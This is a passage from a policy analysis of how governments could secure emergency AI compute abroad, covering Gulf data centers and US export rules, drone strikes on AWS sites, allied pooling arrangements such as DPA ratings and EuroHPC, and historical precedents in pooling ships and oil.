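The capacity in use is much smaller than the capacity planned. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s into the UAE and had licenses for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Together, these equal about 26,000 H100s, or little more than a thousandth of the world's total. The same month, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Authorized chips have not necessarily been delivered, though, and Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, report that chip exports and construction had stalled before July 2026.

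The US government could press Microsoft's headquarters over its chips in the UAE, much as it could press the cloud company over Dublin. At the Stargate site, it could press OpenAI and Oracle, but G42 controls the building and would presumably answer to Abu Dhabi first. At a site that Humain owns and runs, the US government would have no American operator to instruct, and its main power would be to withhold the next delivery of chips.

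### What the July 2026 rule changed

On July 10, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security ended the license requirement for most large buyers of AI chips in the UAE. Before then, each shipment of advanced chips generally needed a license. Under the new rule, three groups can receive them without one:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
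- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Everyone else still needs a license or a place on the list. The Commerce Department has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list. A shipment can go without a license only if the final recipient and every end user have approval. The rule doesn't cover Saudi Arabia, where Humain still needs licenses.

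The rule makes it harder for US officials to bargain over each delivery. When Microsoft needed a license, officials could attach new conditions to the shipment. Now they would have to threaten to take Microsoft off the list, a much bigger step that would hurt an American company. Leber and colleagues find it unclear what the United States got in return for relaxing the controls.

Washington kept more bargaining power over G42 and Core42. Their approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless the Bureau decides otherwise. The Federal Register text says they must reapply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, but it doesn't explain what becoming one involves. If G42 moved its headquarters and legal registration to the United States, Washington would have a stronger claim over it based on nationality. But the Defense Production Act still wouldn't apply to its machines in Abu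 Dhabi, and sanctions law usually wouldn't either if a separate Emirati subsidiary owned them.

The rule may also have made it easier for the UAE to take over an American company's chips. US export controls can apply when a chip changes hands within a foreign country, not just when it crosses a border. A license naming Microsoft as the only user would therefore have given it a legal argument against handing its chips to an Emirati ministry. UAE government agencies have been approved recipients since July, so a transfer to one of them might not need a license. The company and the US government could still object, but export law would give them less support.

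### Whether Washington has a right to emergency use

No public clause seems to give the US government emergency use of AI compute in the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The July 2026 rule contains no such clause. The full texts of the 2025 agreements do not appear to be public, so they could include a private promise, but a planner should not count on one. The Gulf's data-embassy laws would not give the US government emergency use either, because they mainly concern whose law governs a customer's data.

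A useful clause would have to state how many chips the government could use, how soon and for how long, which tenants would lose their machines, and who would compensate them. If the clause only promised to "cooperate in an emergency", officials would have to negotiate all of this during the crisis, while existing customers kept using the chips.

Three parties would need to agree: the operator to run the job, its tenants to accept the interruption, and the host government to let the work continue. An export license could secure the first two agreements, because the operator can write the terms into its tenants' contracts. The UAE government would have to make its own promise, and the best time to ask was probably before the United States dropped the license requirement.

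The US government could also rent chips in the Gulf in advance, like any other customer. It would have to pay for them even when it didn't need them, unless it let the operator rent them to others until an emergency. Such a contract would be more reliable than a vague promise, but it wouldn't protect the data center from attack.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Iran was responding to Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against it. According to Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, AWS reported structural damage and power cuts, and water used to put out fires caused further damage.

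AWS divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones. Each zone has one or more data centers and its own power and network connections, so that a fire or power cut in one zone should not affect the others. AWS said the strikes left two of the three UAE zones "significantly impaired", according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The third kept working, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the damaged zones. Customers in both countries had trouble with basic services such as rented servers, storage and databases.

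EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* reported that AWS first estimated it would take "at least a day" to restore power and connections, then stopped giving a date. AWS told customers to move their work and internet traffic out of the Middle East. It advised those with backups in other regions to restore their systems from them, "ideally in Europe", according to 404 Media.

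More than six months later, much of the capacity was still unavailable. On September 15 AWS said it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in one of the UAE zones (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or data they could still reach. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no completion date.

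AWS first reported damage to only one facility in Bahrain. By September it was describing damage in several zones there, more than its services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). The zones in an AWS region are far enough apart for the region to survive a local accident, but they are within 100 kilometers of each other, and Iran's long-range drones can fly more than ten times that distance.

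AWS did not say how many AI chips the damaged sites held, so it is unclear what share of the Gulf's AI compute was lost in the strikes. The strikes are still good evidence of how long a damaged AI data center can stay out of service, because it needs the same power, cooling and network connections as an ordinary one, and its chips may be harder to replace.

### Counting compute near a conflict

A site's average reliability is a poor guide to whether it will work during a war. Suppose a company has 30,000 chips in a Gulf country, spread evenly over three zones, and there is a 10% chance each year of a war that knocks out two of the zones. The chips otherwise always work. In a crisis that could come at any time, the company would have 28,000 chips available on average. But if the crisis is the war itself, it would have only 10,000, and a planner preparing for that war should use the lower number.

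The same site could be useful in a different emergency. If criminals attacked hospital software while the Gulf was at peace, chips in Abu Dhabi would be as safe as chips in Dublin. But if Iran were behind the cyberattack, it might also attack the site with drones.

Using the site for the US government could also make an attack more likely. According to Brookings, Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This may have been an excuse, since Iran had other reasons to attack American property. But an operator that publicly turned its Gulf machines over to the US government would give Iran a better excuse to attack them.

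A strike on a data center also increases demand for compute elsewhere. When AWS told its Middle Eastern customers to move to Europe, it sent them to a continent with about 5% of the world's AI compute. If a large AI site in the Gulf went down, its customers would be looking for chips at the same time as the government. A planner who subtracts the lost site but assumes the other sites have as much spare capacity as before will still overestimate the compute available.

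Operators can protect their sites better, but not completely. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Brookings lists reinforced buildings, jamming and air defenses as other options, but warns that these are expensive and may fail against repeated attacks by cheap drones. An attacker can also target the power supply. For an emergency job, the cheaper precaution is to keep a copy of the model and the results in another region, so that if the site is lost, the job loses computing time but no finished work.

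### Added capacity, host leverage and targets

Supporters of building in the Gulf argue that the United States may not be able to build all the data centers it needs at home. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed having an AI data center in their area. In a separate survey, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Large sites also have to wait for power lines and transformers. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have money and cheap energy, and are eager to host.

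Egan thinks that if the United States refuses to supply compute to such countries, they may turn to China, and Washington will lose its say over the rules. She recommends continuing to work with the Gulf states on secure data centers, with safeguards to stop those countries from overtaking the United States. But she would keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and its closest allies, and suggests Britain and Australia as partners.

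Brookings warns that a host government could use American companies' dependence on its data centers to influence US decisions, and that moving the machines elsewhere would be costly. During a dispute with Washington, the UAE could apply this pressure without seizing anything, by delaying a permit or finding a reason to limit the data centers' electricity.

The host's leverage depends on how much of the compute it holds and how easily the companies could replace it. The Gulf has little at present, so losing it would not hurt the United States much. Losing the full Abu Dhabi campus would hurt much more, because its 5 gigawatts would equal about a sixth of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026. The diffusion rule's 7% cap would have limited such dependence, and nothing obvious has replaced it.

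The UAE also depends on the United States for new chips, spare parts, software updates and military protection. It would risk losing these if it shut down American data centers, so a deliberate shutdown is unlikely in most crises. That risk would deter the UAE less if it were under attack and wanted the chips for its own defense, because Washington could hardly cut off an ally in the middle of a war over a few thousand chips.

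For an emergency planner, the Gulf sites, like those in Dublin, are probably most useful as somewhere to send ordinary customers while the government takes over chips in Virginia. This would keep the sensitive work away from Iranian drones, but it would work only while the Gulf is at peace, and only for customers whose data may leave the United States.

### The threatened tax on building abroad

On November 20, 2026, President Trump said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries. He argued that China would otherwise take the data centers, and said he would not allow a proposed site in Finland to go ahead (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He gave no rate, start date or list of companies. He said he had not yet told his own officials about the plan, and he urged American communities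 to welcome data centers and make the companies pay for the privilege (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*).

The threat is hard to reconcile with the July rule, which named eight American companies and made it easier for them to build in the UAE. It would also be hard for the president to carry out alone, since a new tax generally needs an act of Congress. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026, the president probably couldn't create one under the emergency economic powers law. Export controls could achieve much the same thing more simply, because the Commerce Department could take companies off the UAE list or enforce the worldwide license requirement more broadly.

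Even an uncertain threat may affect projects that take years to pay for themselves. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) reported that the tax threat added political risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

If a tax did make American companies build at home, it would increase the compute that a US emergency order could clearly reach. A site that moved from Abu Dhabi to Texas would come under the Defense Production Act and would be much harder for Iran to hit. But local opposition and a lack of electricity might prevent the company from building in Texas, and then the site might not get built.

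A company from the region, such as G42, might also build the Abu Dhabi site without an American operator. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give the region's own technology companies an advantage. G42 would probably still want American chips, and the US government could still block their sale. But the US government would have no American operator to ask to run a job at the site.

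## What lets allied governments lend each other compute

A government that cannot compel the use of machines in another country can ask an ally to lend them. As of December 2026, no public agreement seems to oblige any government to lend another the use of commercial AI chips in an emergency. The most useful existing arrangement lets the United States put an ally's order ahead of other customers' at an American data center. Allies' help to the United States is mostly voluntary.

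### What a pool would have to settle

Pooling means several governments put capacity under common rules for who uses it. Suppose the United States, Ireland and Finland each promise 2,000 chips for use against cyberattacks on hospitals. Their agreement would have to settle seven things.

| Term | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Who decides that an attack is serious enough, and whether one country can start the pool alone |
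| Committed capacity | Which 6,000 chips, at which sites and how soon |
| Division | Who gets what if the three governments ask for more than 6,000 |
| Payment | Who pays for the chips, and for keeping them available beforehand |
| Liability | Who compensates customers, such as the German carmaker, that lose their machines |
| Security clearance | Who may run jobs and see the results |
| Authority | Who can tell the operators to start a job |

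How to divide the chips is probably the hardest thing to agree on. Suppose the pool has 6,000 chips, and the United States wants 6,000, Finland 2,000 and Ireland 1,000. Cutting every request by a third would give the United States 4,000, Finland about 1,333 and Ireland about 667. Finland would then have fewer chips than it put in, during an attack on its own hospitals. If each country could instead take back its own contribution first, Finland would get 2,000 and Ireland 1,000, leaving 3,000 for the United States. Small countries would accept this rule more easily, because joining could not leave them with less than they started with.

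Clearance matters even for hospital software. Until someone repairs the flaws that the model finds, a list of them is a guide for attackers.

### How an ally gets priority in the United States

The Defense Production Act counts military and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations as national defense, so an ally can ask the US government for permission to place a rated order with an American supplier. *Special Priorities Assistance*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), sets out the procedure.

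A foreign buyer can seek the rating by two routes. For military needs, the buyer applies to the Defense Department, with its own government as sponsor if that government will use the product. If the Defense Department endorses the request, the request goes to the Commerce Department, which can authorize the rating. For critical infrastructure, the buyer applies directly to Commerce and must also ask the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for a written determination that the work promotes US national defense.

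Neither route requires a treaty or a prior arrangement with the United States. Ireland's health service could use the infrastructure route to ask for time on chips in Virginia. If Washington agreed, the cloud company would have to accept the order on the same terms as an American one, and Ireland would pay the normal price. The Act would protect the company if the carmaker sued over its lost computing time.

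Officials have discretion over whether to approve a request. The applicant must show an urgent need and a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself, and officials may turn down a buyer who is trying to get a lower price or escape the supplier's usual terms. eCFR gives no deadline for a decision. An emergency order can require the company to answer within six hours of receiving it, but getting two American agencies to approve the order could take much longer. An ally might save time by asking FEMA for the determination before a crisis. The procedure does not seem to forbid this, though officials may be reluctant to approve a program that does not exist yet.

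The procedure covers "items", which the regulation defines elsewhere to include services. Computing time therefore probably qualifies, although the procedure does not mention cloud services.

The Irish order would also compete with American ones. When two orders have the same rating, a company normally fills the one with the earlier delivery date first, and the Commerce Department can step in if they conflict. An American hospital that needed chips starting Tuesday would go ahead of an Irish one that needed them starting Wednesday. Like the manager of a pool, Commerce would decide who got the chips, but it answers only to the American government.

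### How the United States gets priority abroad

American ratings have no legal force in other countries, so the Defense Department relies on bilateral security of supply arrangements, which let it ask for priority delivery from a partner country's companies. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations lists 16 partners: Australia, Britain, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and Sweden. India became the seventeenth in August 2024. Canada has a separate, closer relationship in which its procurement department can authorize Canadian companies to place rated orders in the United States.

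The four largest Nordic countries are on the list, which is useful because the region has most of Europe's AI compute. Ireland, France, Germany and the Gulf states are not on the list.

The arrangements are weaker than they sound because they rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. When India signed, it and the United States said that Indian companies would join a code of conduct and voluntarily make every reasonable effort to give American orders priority. Several other partners have similar codes. A company that signs one promises only to try, and the arrangement itself gives nobody the power to force it to deliver. The partner government could use its own emergency laws, but only if their conditions are met. Sweden's requisition act, for example, requires a war or the danger of one.

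The arrangements also cover only the Defense Department's contracts, subcontracts and orders. In the cyber crisis, American civilian hospitals would need the computing time, so the department itself would probably have to place the order. It could do that more easily if the attack also threatened military hospitals or bases.

It is unclear whether the arrangements cover cloud services. The announcement of the Indian arrangement referred to "goods and services" that promote national defense, which is broad enough to include computing. But defense officials designed these arrangements to speed up deliveries of goods such as engine parts, and there seems to be no public case of anyone using one to get computing time. When an engine part is late, a factory usually reorders its production schedule. A cloud company that moved an American job to the front of the queue would have to take chips from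 a customer already using them, and a voluntary code would give it little protection if that customer sued.

Suppose the Defense Department asks for the 10,000 chips near Helsinki. It can send the request through Finnish officials, and the operator's subsidiary can agree to give up the 2,000 chips it uses itself. The other 8,000 are under contract to the carmaker, so the subsidiary would have to buy the carmaker out or wait for a Finnish order.

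### The EU's experts on call

The European Union has a better-organized reserve, but it provides people rather than compute. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies under contract to help after serious cyberattacks. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, runs it with a budget of €36 million over three years.

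Member states' cyber authorities, the EU's own institutions and certain countries associated with the EU's digital funding program can call on the reserve, but the United States cannot. ENISA must answer a member state or an EU institution within 48 hours. If several requests arrive at once, it weighs factors such as how severe each incident is, what kind of organization it affects and whether it could spread across borders. The EU pays for the services, and the agreement between the company and the user includes the liability terms.

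This is most of what a compute pool would need. At an assumed €2 per chip-hour, the €36 million budget would rent 10,000 chips for 75 days. But chips are harder to keep in reserve than experts. A security company can have its staff work for other clients until ENISA calls, and the EU can use leftover hours for preventive work such as testing hospitals' defenses. Unused chip-hours can't be saved for later, so to avoid wasting them an operator would have to rent the reserved chips to customers who agreed to give them up at short notice. Those customers would expect a discount.

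The experts would also be more useful if they had compute. A team that arrives at a hospital in Cork can isolate infected machines and restore backups, but without compute it cannot read millions of lines of software in a weekend. A future version of the reserve could contract for both experts and compute.

### NATO and the intelligence agencies' clouds

NATO asks its members to prepare their civilian services for a crisis and has set seven baseline requirements. One is that telecommunications and cyber networks should keep working, with enough backup capacity. Each ally has to meet this requirement at home but doesn't have to keep spare chips for the others. NATO also has a disaster response center that passes on requests for help and matches them with offers. The center could circulate a request for compute, but it has no machines to send and cannot compel an ally to offer any.

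Even an attack that triggered Article 5, NATO's collective defense clause, would not oblige allies to share compute. Article 5 commits each ally to take "such action as it deems necessary", so an ally could send troops or money and keep its chips. The clause does not cover Ireland, which is not a NATO member.

In November 2025 NATO's communications agency signed a contract with Google for a disconnected cloud to support an analysis and training center in Poland. The cloud gives NATO staff a secure place to work with sensitive data, but NATO bought it as a service, so it isn't capacity that members have agreed to share.

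Intelligence agencies have gone furthest in making their clouds work together. In 2024 Australia announced a top-secret cloud that AWS would build at a cost of at least A$2 billion over ten years. Andrew Shearer, the head of Australia's intelligence community, had said the previous year that it would be able to work with the American and British equivalents. Clearance is less of an obstacle between these agencies because they already trust one another's staff. But the connection is mainly for exchanging data, and there is no public figure for how many AI chips these clouds have, nor any public rule for lending the chips. Most engineers who maintain hospital software would also lack the clearance to log in.

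### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025, brings together friendly countries to secure the supply chains behind AI, so it seems a natural group to set up a compute pool. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, it included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan by June 2026. Bean considers it the best-placed group of its kind, but notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused, and object to the absence of Canada and Mexico.

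On November 15, 2026, ten members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that they want to protect sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how, and critical infrastructure, which covers ports, energy networks and digital systems. Critical infrastructure would plausibly include data centers.

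The declaration proposes five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of advanced AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of the technology

None of them is responsible for sharing compute in an emergency, although the last could take this on. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) reports that the declaration establishes a "common understanding" of what needs protection. It creates no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report.

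The San Francisco Declaration is chiefly meant to keep hostile governments from stealing, controlling or disrupting the signatories' technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) likewise describes its purpose as fighting unauthorized transfers and misuse. A country could do everything in the declaration without lending any compute to an ally.

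In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, not for lending compute. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project, worth up to $50 million, would check cargo passing through Panama.

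Ireland and the Nordic countries did not sign in November. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the Commission signed the original declaration for the EU in June, which gives the EU members among them some connection to the initiative. But that signature does not commit data centers in Finland or Ireland, and Norway and Iceland are not in the EU. Three days before the November signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. According to 观察者网, the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission to sign later that week, but apparently no public report had confirmed this by early December.

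All of America's nine partners in the declaration except Qatar and the UAE also have security of supply arrangements with the Defense Department. These older arrangements, which include the Nordic countries, are therefore more useful than the new declaration to an American planner who wants chips quickly.

### Europe's shared supercomputers

European governments already pool some compute, mostly for science. Through an organization called EuroHPC, the EU and more than 30 countries pay for supercomputers together and divide the computing time. One of these supercomputers is LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland. The EU controls up to half of its time, and a group of mostly northern European countries shares the rest in proportion to what each contributed.

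EuroHPC's founding regulation also provides for emergencies. The EU can ask EuroHPC's executive director for direct access to the machines for crisis management and other urgent needs. Researchers normally have to apply for time and wait for a decision. The rule covers the EU's share and does not specify a kind of crisis, so it could be used to check hospital software.

These machines are small next to the commercial clouds. JUPITER, in Germany, is one of the largest, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is about a thousandth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but more than twice the size of the Dublin site. Its operator would also be interrupting scientists on a public machine rather than a carmaker with a commercial contract. The United States has no right to request computing time under the emergency rule, though the EU might choose to run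 a job that helped both sides.

| Term | US ratings for allies | Security of supply arrangements | EU Cybersecurity Reserve | EuroHPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An ally's request and US approval | A Defense Department request | A serious cyber incident | An emergency request from the EU |
| Committed capacity | None | None | Experts under contract | The EU's share of the machines |
| Division | Mostly by delivery date | No rule | Severity and other criteria | Shares based on contributions, with emergency access |
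| Payment | The ally, at normal prices | The US buyer | The EU | Members paid for the machines in advance |
| Liability | US law protects the supplier | Local law and the contract | Set by agreement | Set by terms of access |
| Clearance | Left to the parties | Left to the parties | The EU vets the companies | Set by terms of access |
| Authority | The Commerce Department | None over foreign companies | ENISA | The executive director |

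Only EuroHPC has both chips and a rule for using them in a crisis. The American ratings cover far more chips, but no one has set any of them aside.

### Plans to build together in peacetime

Most proposals for allied cooperation on compute are about having more of it in a few years. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), is the most detailed. It proposes that democracies speed up approval of one another's data center investments and coordinate industrial policy where they depend on outsiders for supplies such as critical minerals. It also calls for joint research on AI safety and security, and common standards for reporting incidents.

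They base their case on a financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. Construction speed mattered most. A year's delay would cost an American site about $550 million over its life, or 5.5% of its value, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. They estimate that a large project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

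New data centers take too long to build to help in an emergency. A site that Britain approved on the first day of a cyberattack would open almost three years later. Some allies also have little computing power to lend in the meantime. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than one campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. They know of no major AI clusters operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. For the next few years, the United States would therefore do most of the lending.

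Governments could still use the building program to prepare for a crisis. Britain, for example, could offer an American company a faster permit if the company set aside 5% of the new site's capacity for allied emergencies and said so in its customers' contracts. The company would gain months of revenue, and customers would know the terms before they signed. Adding such a clause after the site had filled up would be much harder.

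Washington could also give allies access to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform for AI research. Under the order, officials are to look for chances to collaborate with other countries and to vet outside users strictly. One machine planned for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips, ten times as many as the Dublin site. The government doesn't need a rated order to interrupt scientists' work on machines it owns, so these could be some of the easiest chips to lend. But access for joint research would not by itself give an ally any claim to the machines in an emergency.

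Mid-sized powers could also build shared compute without the United States. Some European politicians and researchers have called for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund jointly. Britain, Canada, France and Japan, for example, could pay for one large site and agree on shares in advance, as LUMI's members did. They would own the machines and not need to displace anyone's customers. They would still have to choose a host country, which would have the first chance to seize the site.

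Europe's recent record suggests this would be slow. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories". A year later, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, no construction had begun. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, by contrast, went from receiving its first Nvidia chips to running an estimated 100,000 of them in six months of 2025.

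### Whether allies would keep the chips for themselves

The obvious objection to pooling compute is that members would hoard it. An attack that closes hospitals in Ireland may close them in Finland the same week, and a Finnish minister would struggle to explain why Finnish chips were checking Irish software. Finland's emergency law might also let the government require companies to get a permit before selling computing time abroad.

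The United States acted similarly in June 2026. The Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Anthropic said the department had cited a risk that the models could fall into the wrong hands. A State Department representative said that protecting critical technologies did not conflict with spreading American ones, and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding.

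That order concerned models, but it also matters for lending chips. If the United States lent Ireland 10,000 chips but barred Irish engineers from using the best model for finding flaws, Ireland would gain much less than it expected. An agreement to lend compute should specify which models the borrower can use, or let cleared American staff run the job and send back the results.

The best answer to the objection is that countries can share the results of defensive work without giving anything up. Hospitals in many countries use the same operating systems, databases and medical software. If three governments each used 6,000 chips for a month to check the same product, they would use 18,000 chip-months to learn what one of them could have learned with 6,000. If each checked a different product and they exchanged the repairs, each would get three times as much checking from its own chips, without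 lending any.

Lending 10,000 chips would also use only a very small share of those the United States has at home. Attackers could use an unrepaired flaw in Irish hospitals to practice for their next American target.

This answer works less well for other jobs. A government that is planning military operations or training a secret model does not want to share the results, so an ally that lent it chips would have fewer chips and get no results in return. Governments may even want to keep flaws in ordinary software secret, because intelligence agencies sometimes use them to break into other countries' systems. A small country also has less compute to spare. If Ireland lent 2,000 chips from the Dublin site, it would lose the use of a fifth of the site's chips, which it might need itself within days.

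Allies would be more likely to keep a small promise than a large one. An agreement limited to repairing civilian software, with a fixed number of chips and a right to take them back on a few days' notice, would require less of ministers in a crisis. Operators could also write it into their contracts with customers, and host governments could approve it beforehand. The chips would then become available automatically when the trigger was met, and a government that wanted to hoard them would have to publicly stop a job that was already running.

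## How quickly allies have pooled ships, oil and medical supplies

Allies have pooled scarce supplies before, and how quickly they did so depended largely on what they had arranged in advance. In March 2026, 32 countries agreed to release oil from their reserves 11 days after a war in the Middle East began. In the First World War, the Allies fought for more than three years before they put their merchant ships under common rules.

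| | Merchant ships, 1917–18 | US-owned ships under foreign flags | Oil, 2026 | Vaccines, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Heavy losses to submarines | A national emergency | A near-halt to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz | A cut in AstraZeneca's deliveries |
| Committed capacity | None beforehand | On paper, every ship that US citizens own | Reserves worth at least 90 days of imports | 300 million doses, on a best-efforts basis |
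| Sharing rule | Joint import programs and equal sacrifice | The United States comes first | Each country puts its share on the market | By population within the EU, but no rule between the EU and Britain |
| Time from crisis to first delivery | About 13 months | Untested | About two weeks | Two weeks, but for far fewer doses than promised |
| Main failure | It came late | Other countries had a claim to the same ships | It was small next to the lost supply | Two buyers had a claim to the same factories |

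### Merchant ships in the First World War

For most of the war, each ally found its own ships, and Britain, which had the largest merchant fleet, helped the others when they ran short. In 1915 and 1916, about 600 British ocean-going ships were working for France and Italy. Arthur Salter, who was in charge of requisitioning ships for the British government, later described this help as improvised. His example in *Allied Shipping Control* (Salter, 1921) is a sudden coal shortage that brings a French mission to London, where British officials have to judge on the spot whether France needs the ships more than Britain does. The officials had little information, because the governments had not fully surveyed even their own needs.

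In January 1917 Britain, France and Italy set up a joint shipping committee, which achieved almost nothing. Salter blamed this partly on its membership, which included neither ministers who could commit their governments nor the officials who arranged ships from day to day. Then German submarines began sinking merchant ships without warning. Britain's losses rose from an average of 24 ocean-going ships a month in 1916 to 80 a month in the first half of 1917.

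On November 3, 1917, the three governments agreed to share the burden of finding ships for food. At a conference in Paris that began later that month, the Allies rejected a proposed international board with executive powers and chose a council of ministers with a permanent staff in London. The United States took part too. The Allied Maritime Transport Council first met on March 11, 1918, 43 months after Britain entered the war and 13 months after the unrestricted submarine campaign began. The shorter period is the fairer measure of the delay, since Salter thought shipping had not been a critical problem before the winter of 1916–17.

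Each Allied nation kept managing its own ships, while the Council matched the Allies' imports to the space available, as the American ambassador in London explained in a 1918 telegram (Page, in *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Page) to the Secretary of State*). Specialists from each country listed the imports it needed, and eventually 20 committees, one for each type of goods, compared the lists and cut them. Each country then sent its own ships to collect its agreed share, and Britain diverted some of its ships to cover the gaps. If there were still too few ships, each country went short by roughly the same proportion. In April 1918 Britain diverted shipping space for 109,000 tons of grain to France and 92,000 tons to Italy.

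The Council's first balance sheet showed, even without figures for the United States, that the Allies wanted to import 10 million tons more than their ships could carry. To help the committees choose what to cut, the Council's staff told them in September that every 5,000 tons they gave up would bring another 1,000 American soldiers to France.

The Council directly commanded only about 480,000 tons of ships, all of them chartered neutral vessels. Britain, France and Italy each chartered a third of the neutral ships they obtained and let the Council direct them, according to a cable from the American delegate, Stevens (1918), in *Raymond B. Stevens, Vice-Chairman, Shipping Board, and Representative, Allied Maritime Transport Council*. The United States refused to make a similar arrangement for the neutral ships it chartered, according to the U.S. State Department's *Representation of the United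 States on the Allied Maritime Transport Council*.

Sharing information also saved ships. Italy needed at least 600,000 tons of coal a month, but in 1917 it had imported only about 440,000 tons a month and had used up its reserves. Nearly all of it came from Britain by the long sea route. Under the new plan, mines in southern France supplied part of Italy's coal, and Britain was to replace what France gave up by sending coal across the Channel. Italy got almost all of its 600,000 tons without using more ships. But France did not get its replacement coal, because Britain could not supply enough and French ports could not unload it fast enough.

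Food relief for occupied Belgium shows that a joint guarantee can falter when no one is responsible for fulfilling it. In late 1917 the Allies guaranteed ships to carry the food, but no government was responsible for providing them, and by April 1918 the relief effort was close to collapse. The Council then gave its staff the job of securing the ships. Britain and the United States provided 50,000 tons of shipping each, and over the next six months Belgium received more than nine-tenths of the planned food.

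The war ended eight months after the Council's first meeting, so the arrangement never faced its hardest test. Salter admitted that Britain had been the only country with spare ships to lend its allies, so it could always enforce a program by refusing to lend ships. The United States, with 72% of the world's AI compute, would be in the same position in a compute pool. The pool might work smoothly as long as Washington agreed with its decisions.

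Britain and the United States acted much faster in the Second World War. They announced a joint shipping board in January 1942, less than two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But the US Army and Navy controlled most American shipping and would not share control with the board, which was largely inactive by spring 1943.

### American ships under foreign flags

After the Second World War, many American companies registered their ships in countries such as Liberia and Panama, where taxes were lower and crews cheaper. The US government expected to get these ships back in an emergency, and called them the "effective US control" fleet. The ships had American owners but were under another country's law, much like American-operated compute in Dublin.

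The government's legal claim to these ships is stronger than its claim to foreign compute under the Defense Production Act. The U.S. Code's *Title 46—Shipping* lets the secretary of transportation requisition any vessel "owned by citizens of the United States" in a national emergency. It lists ships registered in the United States separately, which suggests that the citizen-owned ships include those registered abroad. The Maritime Administration interprets the law that way in *Effective U.S. Control (EUSC)/Parent Company*.

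But the country where a ship is registered, known as its flag state, can also requisition it. *Liberia's right to seize US ships*, a 1980 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, pointed out that the United States had never disputed this right and had no treaty protecting its own claim to the ships. It added that a captain who disobeyed Liberia could lose his license, and that Liberia had successfully barred its ships from supplying oil to Israel during the 1973 war. In October 2025, Liberia issued new guidance on carrying military cargo (Liberia Maritime Authority's *General Guidance on Consideration of Carriage of Certain Military Cargo* (2025)).

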